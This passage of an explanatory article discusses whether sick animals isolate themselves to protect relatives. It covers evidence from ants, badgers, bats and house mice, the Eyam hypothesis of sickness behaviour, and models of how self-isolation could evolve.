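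These ants are less certain to be close relatives than those in the single-queen colonies, because Dawson and colleagues collected them from supercolonies, in which many nests with many queens form one large society. Workers there may be hardly more related to one another than to the rest of the local population. The signal could still have evolved in ancestors with smaller colonies, or selection could maintain it because a dying sterile worker gives up so little.

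### Badgers and other mammals

A 1981 report described badgers with tuberculosis that left their group, settled in separate burrows and died there. Stockmaier and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. They say that systematic studies of active self-isolation are lacking outside the eusocial insects, whose colonies have a few breeders and many workers that do not reproduce.

*Infection connections*, from the University of Exeter, describes a study in which more than 50 wild badgers wore collars that recorded their contacts. Badgers infected with tuberculosis had weaker connections with their own group than uninfected ones. But the researchers add, in an article for The Conversation, that infected badgers formed more links with other groups, which helps the disease spread through the population. Garnett, Delahay and Roper (2005) compared eight pairs of badgers matched for sex, age class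 and social group, with one infected animal in each pair. The infected badgers had home ranges about 50% larger on average.

An infected badger that avoids its relatives but meets strangers may still gain under Hamilton's rule, because it protects animals that share its genes. But unlike isolation in the theory, this behaviour does not contain the disease. Roaming widely could also be a cause of tuberculosis infection rather than a result of it.

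Sick mammals often have fewer contacts without leaving their group. Stockmaier and colleagues call this passive self-isolation. Vampire bats injected with LPS, for example, groom others less but stay in the group, where other bats still feed them. Stockmaier and colleagues doubt that passive self-isolation evolved specifically to reduce contact.

### Why infection makes animals feel ill

Sick animals of many species become lethargic, eat less and lose interest in company. The immune and nervous systems produce these changes, known as sickness behaviour, so they are not simply damage done by the pathogen. They need an evolutionary explanation because they increase the risk of starvation and predation.

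In 1988 Benjamin Hart proposed that sickness behaviour helps the sick animal itself. Lethargy saves energy for fever, which helps to fight infection, and eating less deprives pathogens of iron. Shakhar and Shakhar doubt that this explains everything. Mild infections can cause fatigue without fever, animals that stop grooming lose heat because their fur insulates less well, and eating less leaves less energy for fever. The liver can also lower iron in the blood within hours, much faster than a change in diet could. But when researchers in 1979 force-fed mice that had lost their appetite during a bacterial infection, the mice died at high rates, which suggests that eating less can help a sick animal.

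Shakhar and Shakhar propose that sickness behaviour also evolved to protect relatives. They call this the Eyam hypothesis, after an English village that isolated itself during a plague outbreak in 1666. Three quarters of the villagers reportedly died, but the surrounding communities escaped. A lethargic animal meets fewer others, and one that eats and drinks little contaminates less shared food and water. It may also look or smell ill, which keeps others away. *The Inclusive Behavioral Immune System* (2019) suggests that kin selection may have favoured both displaying and detecting these signs. Researchers could test this in other species using comparisons like Dawson and colleagues' study of pupae with and without workers.

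Both explanations can be true, and both predict that a sick animal will rest. Their predictions differ when protecting relatives uses energy. Energy saving would not easily explain why an animal left a warm nest and food and died sooner as a result. The dying ants did this, but no systematic study has shown it in a mammal. It would also help to know whether animals that have regained their strength but are still infectious keep avoiding their relatives.

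Another test is to compare sick animals among relatives with sick animals among non-relatives. If sickness behaviour only saves energy, relatedness should make no difference. Shakhar and Shakhar predict stronger sickness behaviour in more closely related groups. They also suggest suppressing this behaviour with drugs and checking whether the infection then spreads faster while the illness takes the same course.

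### A direct test in mice

Lopes, Block and colleagues (2018), in *No evidence for kin protection in the expression of sickness behaviors*, tested whether sick house mice reduce contact more when they live with close relatives. They first studied more than 250 wild mice in a barn near Zurich, where antennas recorded which tagged mice met in 40 nest boxes. They injected some mice with LPS and measured relatedness from DNA. Among 33 injected mice, those with closer relatives in their group did not reduce contact more. Relatedness also made no clear difference across 264 pairs of mice.

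Sick mice in the barn might have wanted to be alone but found no empty box, so Lopes and colleagues put females in groups of four, with four boxes per group. Two mice in each group were sisters, and the other two had no close relatives in the group. After an LPS injection, mice with a sister in the group did not reduce contact more than mice without one. They also made no fewer visits to the shared food and water.

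Lopes and colleagues say their results "strongly oppose" the hypothesis. The results are evidence against the idea that mice adjust their sickness behaviour to the relatives around them, but weaker evidence against a fixed response, in which a sick mouse withdraws equally from a sister and a stranger. Such a response could have evolved if the ancestors of these mice usually lived among relatives. To test this, researchers would have to compare closely related species whose groups differ in relatedness.

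Lopes and colleagues also cite a study in which female house sparrows injected with LPS were less likely to abandon their nests if they had more young. This is weaker evidence against kin protection, because a mother who leaves may protect her young from infection but let them starve. Caring about others can therefore be a reason to stay, as with Toxvaerd's essential contacts.

### Could isolation evolve from nothing?

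Even if selection can maintain isolation once it is common, it may not favour the first animals to isolate. In the earlier calculation with R0 = 3, isolating completely when nobody else did was worthwhile only at a weight above 0.92, so those first animals would need relatives that were almost clones.

Isolation could start more easily if animals first reduced their contacts only slightly, because small reductions do little harm to the animal making them. In Lynch and colleagues' main calculations, the Herd Immunity equilibrium disappears at a weight of about 0.07. Read as relatedness, this is between the values for first and second cousins. It is more relevant to whether isolation could evolve from nothing than 0.00001, which is only enough to sustain existing isolation. Close relatives may also inherit the same tendency to isolate, which would help it become established.

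Lynch and colleagues did not study whether isolation is evolutionarily stable in a mixed population. A rare animal that goes out while sick avoids the disadvantages of isolating and still benefits when others isolate. Its descendants could become more common within the group, but groups with many such animals would have more disease. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a model that tracks animals that isolate and animals that don't over many generations in separate groups, including how often animals and infections move between groups.
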